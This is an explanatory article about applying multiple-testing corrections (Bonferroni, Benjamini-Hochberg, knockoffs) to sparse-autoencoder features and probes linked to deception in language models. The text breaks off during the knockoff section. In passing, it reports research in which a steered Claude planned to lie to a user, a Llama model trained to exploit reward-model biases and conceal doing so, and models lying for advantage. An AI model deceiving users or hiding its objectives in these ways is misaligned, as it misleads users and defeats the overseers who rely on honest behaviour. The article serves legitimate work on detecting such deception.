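# Should false discovery rate control govern reports of model features linked to unsafe behaviour?

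## How researchers search a model for features linked to unsafe behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. AI safety researchers hope to use it to find features, or internal signals, that rise when a language model deceives, conceals something or helps with a harmful request. A reliable feature could warn developers about an answer that looks harmless. Current methods produce tens of thousands of candidate features, sometimes millions, and a computer can compare all of them with a collection of deceptive and honest answers within an hour. Some will appear linked to deception by chance. Researchers disagree about how much that matters and what anyone who reports such links should be required to do about it.

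### Activations, features and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use these numbers as input.

A researcher learns little by reading the list one number at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron (one position in the list) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

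A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant b:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the f values. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each token from only a few directions. Each direction is a feature (many papers write "latent"), and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on that input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model from the AI company Anthropic. On average,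 fewer than 300 features in each SAE were active on a given token.

SAE training uses no labels, so nobody decides beforehand which concepts the features will match. A probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks a target, such as deceptive versus honest, collects labelled examples and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The authors of *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did this with logistic regression, for deception in general and for fabrication and omission separately. A probe is one detector for one purpose, while an SAE supplies a huge stock of ready-made candidates, and somebody has to choose among them. (In genomics, which met the same statistical problem earlier, "probe" means something unrelated: a measuring spot on a chip.)

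### One search, step by step

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, documents a complete search and includes the code. The search used a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in its reward model, the model that scores its answers during training, and to hide that it does so.

The search needs two sets of responses, which here came from a public dataset of 3,573 pairs. Each pair answers the same prompt, with one response that conceals the hidden objective and one that confesses it. Most researchers have to label responses themselves. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* used a language model to sort responses into deceptive and honest. As a check, the authors labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the model 85% of the time on whether a response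 was a fabrication. So an appreciable share of labels can be wrong before any testing starts. Researchers can instead instruct the model to answer truthfully or deceptively and use the instruction as the label, as in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025).

The LessWrong author then ran each response through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over the response's tokens, and fed the average to an SAE with 65,536 features. This produced a table with 7,146 rows, one per response, and 65,536 columns, one per feature.

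The author then ran a t-test on each column to compare the concealing responses with the confessing ones. A t-test divides the difference between the two averages by an estimate of how much such differences vary by chance from sample to sample. Each test yields a p-value, and a smaller p-value means the difference is harder to attribute to chance. The post describes paired tests, which compare the two answers to the same prompt, but the published code runs unpaired tests, which ignore the pairing.

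With a p-value for every feature, a researcher can rank the features and report those whose p-values fall below a cutoff. The post's author set the cutoff at about 0.00000076 by dividing the customary 0.05 by the number of features, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction, and reported that 43 features passed. According to Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, practitioners rank features by correlations, by differences between class averages or by a test on each feature. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* uses the second method, selecting the features whose average activation changes most between truthful and deceptive prompts.

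Last, the researcher reads the texts on which a surviving feature is most active, and names it. Feature 6725 became "Generic AI Self-Description" because its top examples were full of stock phrases about being an AI language model. Feature 53054 became "Appreciative Deflection" because its top examples often praise the question and then evade it. Language models can also write the names. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B under the machine-written label "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts". Some names are only loosely related to the target behaviour. The ten most frequent "deception-related" features in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which uses a close relative of the SAE, include "Obscuring information" and "Secrets / confidentiality", but also "Data privacy" and "Negation".

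A name of this sort describes the text that activates a feature, and that text may be about lying without being a lie. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made this point in May 2024, when they first reported such features in a production model. They had found features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time, and had evidence that some of them affect behaviour. When they forced the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. They still cautioned readers against inferring much from the "mere existence" of these features, because a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying in actual use, and human writing used in training contains many stories of betrayal. They thought it more interesting to ask when the features activate. A later result suggests they were right to be cautious. In *The Secret Agenda*,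 DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in situations where lying gave them an advantage, and found that features with automatic "deception" labels rarely activated while the models lied.

### What a p-value measures

For each feature, the test starts from a null hypothesis: the feature has no real association with the target, and any difference in the sample is luck. A feature for which this is true is a null feature. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true and the other assumptions of the test hold. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, states the requirement exactly. A p-value P is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

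Pr(P ≤ c) ≤ c for every c between 0 and 1.

At a cutoff of 0.05, then, a null feature has at most a 5% chance of getting through.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so p = 0.03 does not mean that a feature has a 3% chance of being null. The American Statistical Association warned against this interpretation in a formal statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. Calculating the probability that a feature is null would also require knowing, among other things, how many of the candidates were real to begin with. If none of 65,536 features had anything to do with deception, many would still have p-values near 0.03, even though all of them would be null.

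A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. In the concealment search, the average activation of feature 53054 differed between the two kinds of response by 0.0398, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. Feature 6725 differed by 0.0122, less than a third as much, but its p-value was about 10⁻²⁹. A small difference that varies little from response to response can have a far smaller p-value than a large difference that varies a lot.

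### Many tests at once

When each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. This is the multiple comparisons problem. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* gives the example of a study of a teaching programme that has no effect. The researcher measures five skills: comprehension, expression, mathematics, reading and motor skills. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that at least one skill appears to improve at p below 0.05, and it is usually easy to explain afterwards why the programme should have helped with that skill. Geneticists met the same problem on a larger scale with microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once. *Towards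 Accurate Estimation of the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses* gives the standard illustration, in which researchers compare 10,000 genes between two identical conditions and about 500 have a p-value below 0.05.

The family of tests includes every test from which the researcher chose the results to report. Someone who searches 65,536 features at each of three layers, and writes up only the layer that worked, has a family of 196,608 tests. Readers cannot reconstruct this number themselves, so the ASA statement asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored. Deciding which tests belong in a family also takes some judgement. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sorted the 40 comparisons in one heart attack trial into four families by the question each comparison addressed.

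In a family of m tests, m0 concern null features. The researcher reports R features, of which V are null.

| | Not reported | Reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null features | m0 − V | V | m0 |
| Features with a real association | (m − m0) − (R − V) | R − V | m − m0 |
| All features | m − R | R | m |

The researcher knows m and R. Nobody observes m0 or V, and so every method for limiting false reports has to work through probabilities.

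The older approach limits the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive in the family:

FWER = Pr(V ≥ 1).

The Bonferroni correction does this. It is a severe standard for a search that may turn up dozens of real features, because a single false one among them counts as failure. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed to look at the share of errors in the reported list instead. For one list, that share is the false discovery proportion (FDP):

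FDP = V / max(R, 1).

The maximum in the denominator only ensures that an empty list has a proportion of zero. If a search reports 20 features and 5 of them are null, its FDP is 0.25. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion over repetitions of the study:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

The false discovery rate (FDR) is never larger than the family-wise error rate (FWER), so any method that limits the FWER also limits the FDR. A method that aims only to limit the FDR may not limit the FWER, but it can usually report more findings. Benjamini and Hochberg developed such a method, which uses p-values to select the findings to report and keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level q.

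The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average across repeated studies, so a procedure can meet its FDR target even when a particular list contains a much higher proportion of false findings. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical procedure that reports nothing in half of all studies and lists that are 20% false in the other half. Its FDR is 10%. They also simulated 5,000 repetitions of a study with 5,000 tests, using a procedure that holds the FDR at 10%. In roughly half of the repetitions, more than 10% of the reported findings were false.

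In the worst case, every feature is null, so any non-empty list of reported features is entirely false. For this reason, Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that no method can control the proportion of false discoveries in each single study, although that would be desirable. FDR control can only make non-empty lists rare in this case. With q at 10%, up to one in ten such studies will still report at least one feature.

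An FDR guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over repetitions, and the share in any one set of discoveries can be higher or lower. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied an FDR method to 512 features of a small language model, with the sentiment of film reviews as the target, and selected 129 of them at q = 0.1. The paper wrongly suggests that researchers can then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

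### The question and the three views

Suppose a researcher searches for deception features, finds none at p below 0.05, and relaxes the cutoff to 0.20, where several appear. The looser cutoff lets in more features with no real link to deception, and readers of the report can't tell which they are.

One view is that false discovery rate control should govern these reports. Enkhbayar argues for it because anyone who examines thousands of features will find many apparent correlations by chance, whatever the target. A second view is that loose cutoffs are right for exploratory searches, since a later test on fresh data can remove a false lead but cannot recover a real feature that the first search discarded. A third view is that chance findings are not the main error. Work by Guo and colleagues supports this view: researchers find features by association and then use them to change what a model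 does, but a real association need not show what happens when someone intervenes on the feature.

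## What moving the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 does to false positives

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link to deception, and 100 of them really have one. Each of those 100 has a 50% chance of passing a cutoff of 0.05. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and it rises with the strength of the link and the number of responses. The figures are illustrative, but people who hold any of the three views accept the arithmetic.

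The other 9,900 features are null, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The researcher should therefore expect 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false reports and 100 × 0.50 = 50 true ones, which makes about 91% of the list false.

At a cutoff of 0.20, a null feature is four times as likely to pass as at 0.05, so the expected number of false reports rises to 1,980. The number of true reports rises much less. If the test statistics are normally distributed, a feature with a 50% chance of passing at 0.05 has about a 75% chance at 0.20, which gives about 75 true reports and means that about 96% of all reports are false.

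| Cutoff | False reports | True reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 50 | 91% |
| 0.20 | 1,980 | 75 | 96% |
| Added by the looser cutoff | 1,485 | 25 | 98% |

The rise from 91% to 96% looks small because the first list was already mostly false. The bottom row shows the effect more clearly, with about 59 false features added for each extra real one. The number of features somebody has to examine also grows from 545 to 2,055.

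### Why a 5% cutoff can produce a list that is 91% false

People often confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate, as Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, point out. The false positive rate is the share of null features that pass the cutoff, whereas the false discovery rate describes the reported list. A p-value cutoff limits only the false positive rate. The false discovery rate also depends on how many real features there are to find and how easily the test finds them. *P-values* (2016) gives the formula. If π is the proportion of tested features that are real and c is the cutoff, then

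share of false reports = (1 − π)c / [π × power + (1 − π)c].

In the example, π is 0.01, and a cutoff of 0.05 gives 0.0495 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or 91%. This ratio of expected false reports to all expected reports is very close to the false discovery rate when there are thousands of tests.

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), the odds that a reported finding is true equal the odds before the study multiplied by the ratio of power to cutoff. Before the search, the odds that a given feature is real are 1 to 99. With a cutoff of 0.05, the power is 0.50, so the odds are multiplied by 0.50/0.05 = 10 and rise to about 1 to 10. With a cutoff of 0.20, the power is 0.75, so the odds are multiplied by 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 and rise to about 1 to 26.

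The looser cutoff adds features with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. A real feature has a 25% chance of falling in that range, and a null feature has a 15% chance. A p-value in that range therefore raises the odds that a feature is real by a factor of only 1.7, to about 1 to 59. This is weak evidence, so a researcher who initially thought a feature was probably null should still think so.

The result depends heavily on how many features are real, which nobody knows for deception. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) describes a much worse case, in which a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, about ten of the variants matter, and the power is 60%. At a cutoff of 0.05, about 6 real variants and 5,000 false ones pass, so a variant that passes has roughly a 0.12% chance of being real.

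In some searches, a larger share of the tested features are real. Enkhbayar concluded that about a quarter of the features tested on film reviews carried real information about sentiment. If a quarter of the 10,000 features in the example were real, with the same power as before, 23% of the reported features would be false at a cutoff of 0.05 and 44% at 0.20. The looser cutoff would add 625 true features and 1,125 false ones, which some researchers might accept. But a quarter is probably too high for deception, because Enkhbayar tested only the most active of 32,768 features and sentiment is everywhere in film reviews.

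A looser cutoff can add more real findings than false ones. Storey and Tibshirani discuss a study of 6,215 yeast genes that looked for genetic markers linked to each gene's activity. At a cutoff of 0.00016, 205 genes passed, compared with about 1 expected by chance. At 0.0085, 507 passed, compared with about 53 expected by chance. The looser cutoff added 302 genes, of which about 52 were likely to be false. Real links were common and many were strong, and both cutoffs were far below 0.05. The study also gave the number expected by chance next to each count, so readers could judge whether the looser cutoff was worthwhile.

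Ioannidis shows that a finding is more likely true than false only if the power, multiplied by the ratio of real to null features, is greater than the cutoff. Power falls as the cutoff gets stricter, which limits how much a stricter cutoff helps. In the example with 100 real features, a cutoff of 0.001 would produce, on average, about 10 false reports and 9 true ones. The list would be much cleaner than at 0.05, but about half of it would still be false and it would miss about 91 of the real features.

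All these counts are correct only if the p-values are, so that a null feature has exactly a 5% chance of passing 0.05. Fodor, Tickle and Richardson (2007), in *Towards the uniform distribution of null P values on Affymetrix microarrays*, found that common tests could fail this requirement badly, even in control data where they knew which genes were null. If many null features are correlated with each other, the researcher should still expect 495 false reports at 0.05 on average, but the number in any one search could be much higher or lower.

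### When nothing passes at 0.05

A researcher who tests 10,000 features will almost always find some that pass an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05. Even if every feature were null, the chance that none would pass is 0.95^10,000 with independent tests, which is effectively zero. An empty list therefore suggests that the researcher tested far fewer features, and loosening the cutoff is tempting in a search that small.

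Take ten probes, each trained on a different layer of the model. The researcher tests whether each one separates deceptive from honest responses better than chance on responses it has not seen. Suppose that none of them really does, and that the tests are independent. The chance that at least one probe passes a cutoff c is 1 − (1 − c)¹⁰:

| Cutoff | Chance that at least one useless probe passes |
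|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.10 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 89% |

Now suppose the researcher tries 0.05 first, then 0.10 if nothing passes, then 0.20, and stops as soon as something passes. The chance of a false positive is still 89%, the same as for a researcher who starts at 0.20, because both have something to report whenever the smallest of the ten p-values is 0.20 or less.

The three steps only divide up that 89%. The researcher stops at 0.05 in 40% of such searches, at 0.10 in 25% and at 0.20 in 24%. The remaining 11% produce nothing. When the researcher stops at 0.05, the paper looks like an ordinary report of ten tests at 0.05, and a careful reader would calculate a 40% risk of at least one false positive without knowing that the researcher was willing to go up to 0.20.

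The stepwise search has the small advantage of reporting fewer false probes than a fixed cutoff of 0.20. It stops early, so it lets through about 1.2 useless probes on average, while the fixed cutoff lets through two.

Correlation between probes affects the chance that at least one passes more than it affected the averages. Probes trained on the same responses will often make the same mistakes, which usually lowers that chance. In the extreme case, where all ten probes give the same p-value, it falls to 5% at a cutoff of 0.05 and 20% at 0.20. The stepwise search would still have a 20% error rate, the same as its loosest step.

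The chance of a false positive depends on the loosest cutoff the researcher would have accepted, even if the search stopped sooner. If the researcher had been willing to go to 0.30, the chance of at least one false positive with ten independent probes would be 97%. A researcher who keeps loosening the cutoff until something passes is certain to report something.

Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a single test in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*. An epidemiologist runs a drug trial without setting a cutoff and claims significance at whatever p-value she gets, provided it is no higher than 0.10. If she gets p = 0.01, she claims an error rate of 1%, but her true error rate is 10%. An error rate is how often a procedure goes wrong over many repetitions, including those that turn out differently, so hers depends on what she would have done with different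 data. Chugg and colleagues admit that this feature of p-values is controversial.

### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the p-value

In *Choosing alpha post hoc*, Hemerik and Koning (2025) study the effect of having more than one customary cutoff in a field. They respond to calls, including one from 72 scientists, to lower the usual cutoff for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. If some journals adopt 0.005 and others keep 0.05, a researcher can choose the journal after running the test. She can claim significance at 0.005 if p = 0.003, and can still claim it at 0.05 if p = 0.03.

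Call the two cutoffs a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is the smaller. The researcher uses a₁ if her p-value is at or below it, and a₂ otherwise. Hemerik and Koning assume that the null hypothesis is true and work out how often she rejects it, given the cutoff she ended up using:

- When she uses a₁, she rejects it every time, because she chooses a₁ only after seeing that the p-value is small enough.
- When she uses a₂, she rejects it with probability (a₂ − a₁)/(1 − a₁), which is a little less than a₂.

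The two error rates are 100% and about 4.5% for cutoffs of 0.005 and 0.05. The same formulas apply to a researcher who tests one feature at 0.05 and moves to 0.20 if the result is not significant. Her error rate is 100% when she stays at 0.05 and about 16% (0.15/0.95) when she moves to 0.20.

The 100% figure covers only null features, and every time she uses 0.05 for one of those, she reports a false positive. It doesn't mean that every feature she reports at 0.05 is null. The 0.05 in her paper therefore isn't the error rate of her method. The 16% figure is too low to be that error rate, because it leaves out the null features with the smallest p-values, which are in the 0.05 group. Across both groups, she reports 20% of null features, the same as if she had used 0.20 from the start.

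Hemerik and Koning also measure the overall increase in false positives by dividing each error rate by the cutoff the researcher claims and averaging this ratio over repetitions of the study. If the researcher fixes the cutoff in advance and the test is exact, the ratio is 1. If the researcher chooses between 0.005 and 0.05 after seeing the data, it averages 1.9. By the same calculation, it averages 1.75 for a choice between 0.05 and 0.20, and 2 for a choice among 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

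If a researcher can claim any cutoff up to some limit, and always claims the p-value itself as the cutoff, the average ratio is infinite because very small p-values, though rare when the null hypothesis is true, make the ratio extremely large. The researcher still makes false claims no more often than the loosest cutoff allows, but some of those claims look far more certain than they should.

Measuring the damage with a ratio is a choice, as Koning (2023) acknowledges in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*. Koning defends it on the ground that an error rate of 2% is a serious failure for someone who promised 1%, while 11% is a minor one for someone who promised 10%. *Axioms for validity* (2026) describes the arguments for averaging this ratio as heuristic, but accepts that when a researcher chooses the cutoff from the data, there is generally no hope of keeping the error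 rate below it.

Hemerik and Koning suggest that researchers could register the cutoff before the experiment, or use e-values, which let them choose the cutoff later under a different guarantee.

### p below 0.20 and q = 0.20

In a report, 0.20 may be a cutoff the researcher planned, a cutoff the researcher moved, or a target for the false discovery rate. These are easy to confuse, and they can lead to very different numbers of false positives.

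A researcher can validly decide on p below 0.20 before seeing any results. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) argue against a single stricter cutoff for everyone and ask researchers to report and justify the cutoff they choose when designing a study. With a planned cutoff of 0.20, readers know that each null feature had a 20% chance of passing, and they can estimate how many false positives to expect. But the 10,000-feature search still produces a list that is 96% false, even if the researcher planned the cutoff in advance.

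If the researcher moves the cutoff to 0.20 after finding nothing at 0.05, the error rate is the same as for a planned 0.20, as long as the researcher would not have gone higher. Readers have to take that on trust, and they can't do even that if the paper leaves out the earlier attempts.

A target of q = 0.20 applies to the reported list, not to each null feature. To meet it, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m. It then reports the first k features. If it reports 50 features out of 10,000, every one of them has a p-value of at most

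0.20 × 50/10,000 = 0.001.

In the example, a q of 0.20 corresponds to a cutoff of p below 0.001, which is 200 times stricter than p below 0.20. Even if all 10,000 features were null, only about 10 would be expected to pass the 0.001 cutoff, and 10 is 20% of the 50 features that pass it. On the same assumption, about 2,000 null features would pass a cutoff of p below 0.20. That cutoff produces a list of about 2,055 features in the example, so it corresponds to a q of about 0.97.

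A given q has no fixed equivalent p-value cutoff, because the cutoff depends on how many features have small p-values. With q = 0.20 and only 5 reported features, the cutoff would be 0.0001. In data on 3,170 genes from two types of breast tumour, Storey and Tibshirani reported 160 genes at q = 0.05, and the 159th had a p-value of 0.0036. They used their own method, which first estimates how many genes are null. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which in effect allows for the possibility that all of them might be null, gave 88.

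Storey and Tibshirani also warn against reading q as the probability that a single feature is false. A list at q = 0.20 includes features with very small p-values and others that barely met the cutoff, and the weakest may have a much higher than 20% chance of being false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.20 would usually report at most a few features from the first example in this section, and sometimes none. The links are too weak for the data to identify 50 features at that standard. About 2.4 times as many responses would be enough, if they were independent and otherwise similar. Roughly 40 real features and 10 null ones would then have p-values below 0.001, and the procedure would typically report about 50 features, a fifth of them false. Raising the p-value cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 on the original data lengthens the list but adds no information about which features are real.

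## The case for requiring false discovery rate control

People who would require false discovery rate control argue that anyone acting on a report needs to know roughly how many of its findings are due to chance. A developer who receives a list of 50 features linked to deception, for example, might build monitors on them or tell a regulator that those monitors make the model safer. The developer can't work out how many of the 50 are chance findings from a p-value cutoff alone. In the earlier examples, the same cutoff of 0.05 gave one list that was 23% false and another that was 91% false. A stated q does provide this information, at least as an average over repeated studies.

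The need for false discovery rate control grows as interpretability is used more in audits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that people increasingly propose interpretability methods for safety auditing and regulatory compliance, where an unstable result can create unjustified confidence in a model.

Requiring false discovery rate control would still let researchers use a loose standard, provided they stated it. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a neuroscience paper, tested 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons, of which about 316 would pass p below 0.05 by chance. It set q at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, explaining, among other reasons, that the analysis was exploratory and that the results could be checked against independent maps of the same connections. It also showed how the number of reported connections changed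 as q went from 0.01 to 0.20. A safety researcher could do the same with q = 0.20, and readers would know how loose the standard was.

### Two corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten features and gets the p-values 0.0004, 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.09, 0.11, 0.17, 0.35 and 0.80.

With ten tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two features pass. Each null feature has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, and ten such chances add up to at most 5%, so the risk of any false positive is at most 5%. This holds however the features are related.

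The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) sets the limit for the k-th smallest p-value at q × k/m, which here is q × k/10. The researcher must choose q before looking at the p-values, and then reports every feature up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

| k | p-value | Limit at q = 0.05 | Estimated false share, 10 × p/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 1.5% |
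| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 6.8% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | 15.0% |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 21.3% |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 38.9% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 80.0% |

At q = 0.05, the third p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the researcher reports three features. The fourth p-value exceeds its limit by 0.001. The last p-value within its limit sets the cutoff, so a feature whose p-value exceeds its own limit is still reported if a later p-value is within its limit.

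The last column estimates the share of false findings among the k features with the smallest p-values. If all ten features were null, the researcher would expect 10 × p of them to have a p-value of p or less. Dividing that number by k, the number that actually did, gives the estimate, as *Genomics, Prior Probability, and Statistical Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2004) explains. BH produces the longest list for which this estimate is no higher than q, which is five features at q = 0.10 and seven at q = 0.20. A plain cutoff of p below 0.20 would give eight.

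The choice between the two corrections can decide whether an important claim is supported. In the heart attack trial that Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed, one family of 15 comparisons included deaths in hospital, which had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. The Bonferroni limit was 0.0033, so the results supported claims about allergic reactions and bleeding but not the claim that the new treatment saved lives. With BH at q = 0.05, the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value was 0.013, so the results also supported that claim.

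A rough version of the proof shows where the guarantee comes from. If BH reports R features, its cutoff was q × R/m. A null feature has a probability of q × R/m of falling below that cutoff, and if it does, it adds 1/R to the false share of the list. Multiplying the two gives q/m, whatever R turns out to be. With m0 null features the total is

FDR = q × m0/m,

which is never more than q. The full proof has to deal with the fact that R depends partly on the feature's own p-value. Benjamini and Hochberg completed it for independent tests, and SAE features are often not independent.

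### Why the cutoff adapts to the evidence

Under BH, whether a feature is reported depends partly on the p-values of the others. Suppose the sixth feature in the example had a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.09. At q = 0.05, the researcher would then report five features instead of three. One of the additions would be the feature with p = 0.021, which narrowly missed the cutoff before, even though its own evidence has not changed. A longer list of strong results can include more false features at the same percentage, since two in a list of 40 is the same share as one in a list of 20.

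BH becomes stricter when most of the features searched are null. Suppose the same ten features are part of a search of 1,000, and the other 990 are null, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At q = 0.20, BH now reports nothing, because even the smallest p-value, 0.0004, is above its limit of 0.0002. A plain cutoff of 0.20 reports about 206 features, 198 of them null. In the search of ten, the two rules differed by only one feature. The strongest practical argument for BH is that researchers do not know beforehand how many of the features they search are null, and a fixed cutoff that suits a search with few nulls will fail badly in one with many, and vice versa.

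The same property can be abused. A researcher could add ten features whose link to the target is obvious and uninteresting, such as features that respond to the words of an instruction to lie. BH at q = 0.05 would then report 15 of the 20 features, including five of the original ten instead of three. BH still controls the false discovery rate for the list as a whole, but any false discoveries will be among the features that readers care about. A rule that fixed q but let the researcher choose the family afterwards would therefore achieve little.

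### Precedents from brain scans and gene studies

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a cutoff of p below 0.001, and counting only groups of at least three voxels, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they repeated the analysis with FDR control by BH, and again with FWER control, no voxels were significant, even with the error rate relaxed to 0.25.

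At a cutoff of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. The dead salmon's scan had twice as many, which is not very surprising, because noise in neighbouring voxels tends to be correlated, so false positives come in clumps. At a cutoff of 0.20, about 1,600 voxels would pass by chance.

In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) say the salmon study had one message, which was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, which Taylor and colleagues call a misreading. Many researchers did not make the correction. In the journal version of the study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found corrections in 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) published in five journals in 2008. At one conference poster session, only 9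 of 42 presenters had used any. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

All the main analysis programs already included correction methods, so researchers had the tools they needed. Bennett and colleagues thought that researchers did not want to risk losing results to reduced statistical power, and noted that some corrected one comparison but not another depending on how each came out. This is the best argument for requiring correction rather than advising it, because researchers whose results might not survive correction are the least likely to apply it voluntarily. Bennett and colleagues allowed an exception for researchers who use a loose cutoff to pick out a region and then test it on separate data.

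The dead salmon fMRI study supports correcting for multiple comparisons in general, but not FDR control in particular. When every null hypothesis is true, as in a dead fish, any list of reported voxels is entirely false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ only when some effects are real.

The case for requiring false discovery rate (FDR) control comes from gene-expression studies. *Genomics, Prior Probability, and Statistical Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* simulated a study with 500 tests, 80 of them of real effects, and repeated it 1,000 times with each method set to an error rate of 20%. On average, the Bonferroni correction found about 12 of the 80 real effects and made almost no false reports, while the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure found 59 and made 12 false reports. The false share of BH's reports averaged 16.7%, close to the predicted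 16.8%, which is the 20% error rate multiplied by the share of tests with no real effect (420 of 500). The paper recommended FDR control for exploratory genomics, and control of the family-wise error rate, the chance of making any false report, where even one false positive would be intolerable.

*Multi-species data integration and gene ranking enrich significant results*, a genetic study of alcoholism, gives two other reasons to prefer q-values. They make standards more comparable between studies that run different numbers of tests, and they replace an all-or-nothing verdict with a graded one. In *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* (2017), Lai describes the FDR as a conventional measure of significance for genome-wide expression data. Lai also warns that a q-value is itself an estimate and can be too low, which leads to unexpected failures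 when researchers follow up their findings.

The analogy with genes works well for a safety report that presents a list of features, but less well for one that rests on a single feature. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* argues that FDR control is most useful in fields that routinely run very large numbers of tests, and less useful where accepting a single hypothesis has a large effect on the conclusions. If a developer plans to build a monitor on one deception feature, an average error rate for the 50 features on the list gives little assurance about that feature. The Bonferroni correction, or a fresh test of that feature, fits the decision better.

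Some interpretability researchers already correct in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of circuits (groups of model components that together carry out a task), applied BH at 0.05 to all its hypothesis tests. In one set of 160 tests, 38 were significant, but none of the 20 on circuit quality were. Guo and colleagues, who think researchers should select features by the effect of intervening on them, used BH to pick their initial candidates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. The most direct attempt to apply FDR control to SAE features is Enkhbayar's, which uses a different procedure from BH.

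### The knockoff filter

BH needs a valid p-value for each feature. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the knockoff filter, which doesn't use p-values. It compares each feature with a synthetic counterpart, built so that any real link it has to the target comes through the original features.

The researcher first builds the twins, called knockoffs, from the feature activations, without looking at the labels. The twin of feature j has the same correlation with every other feature as feature j does. Within that constraint, it should resemble feature j as little as possible, because a near copy would be hard to tell from the real feature.

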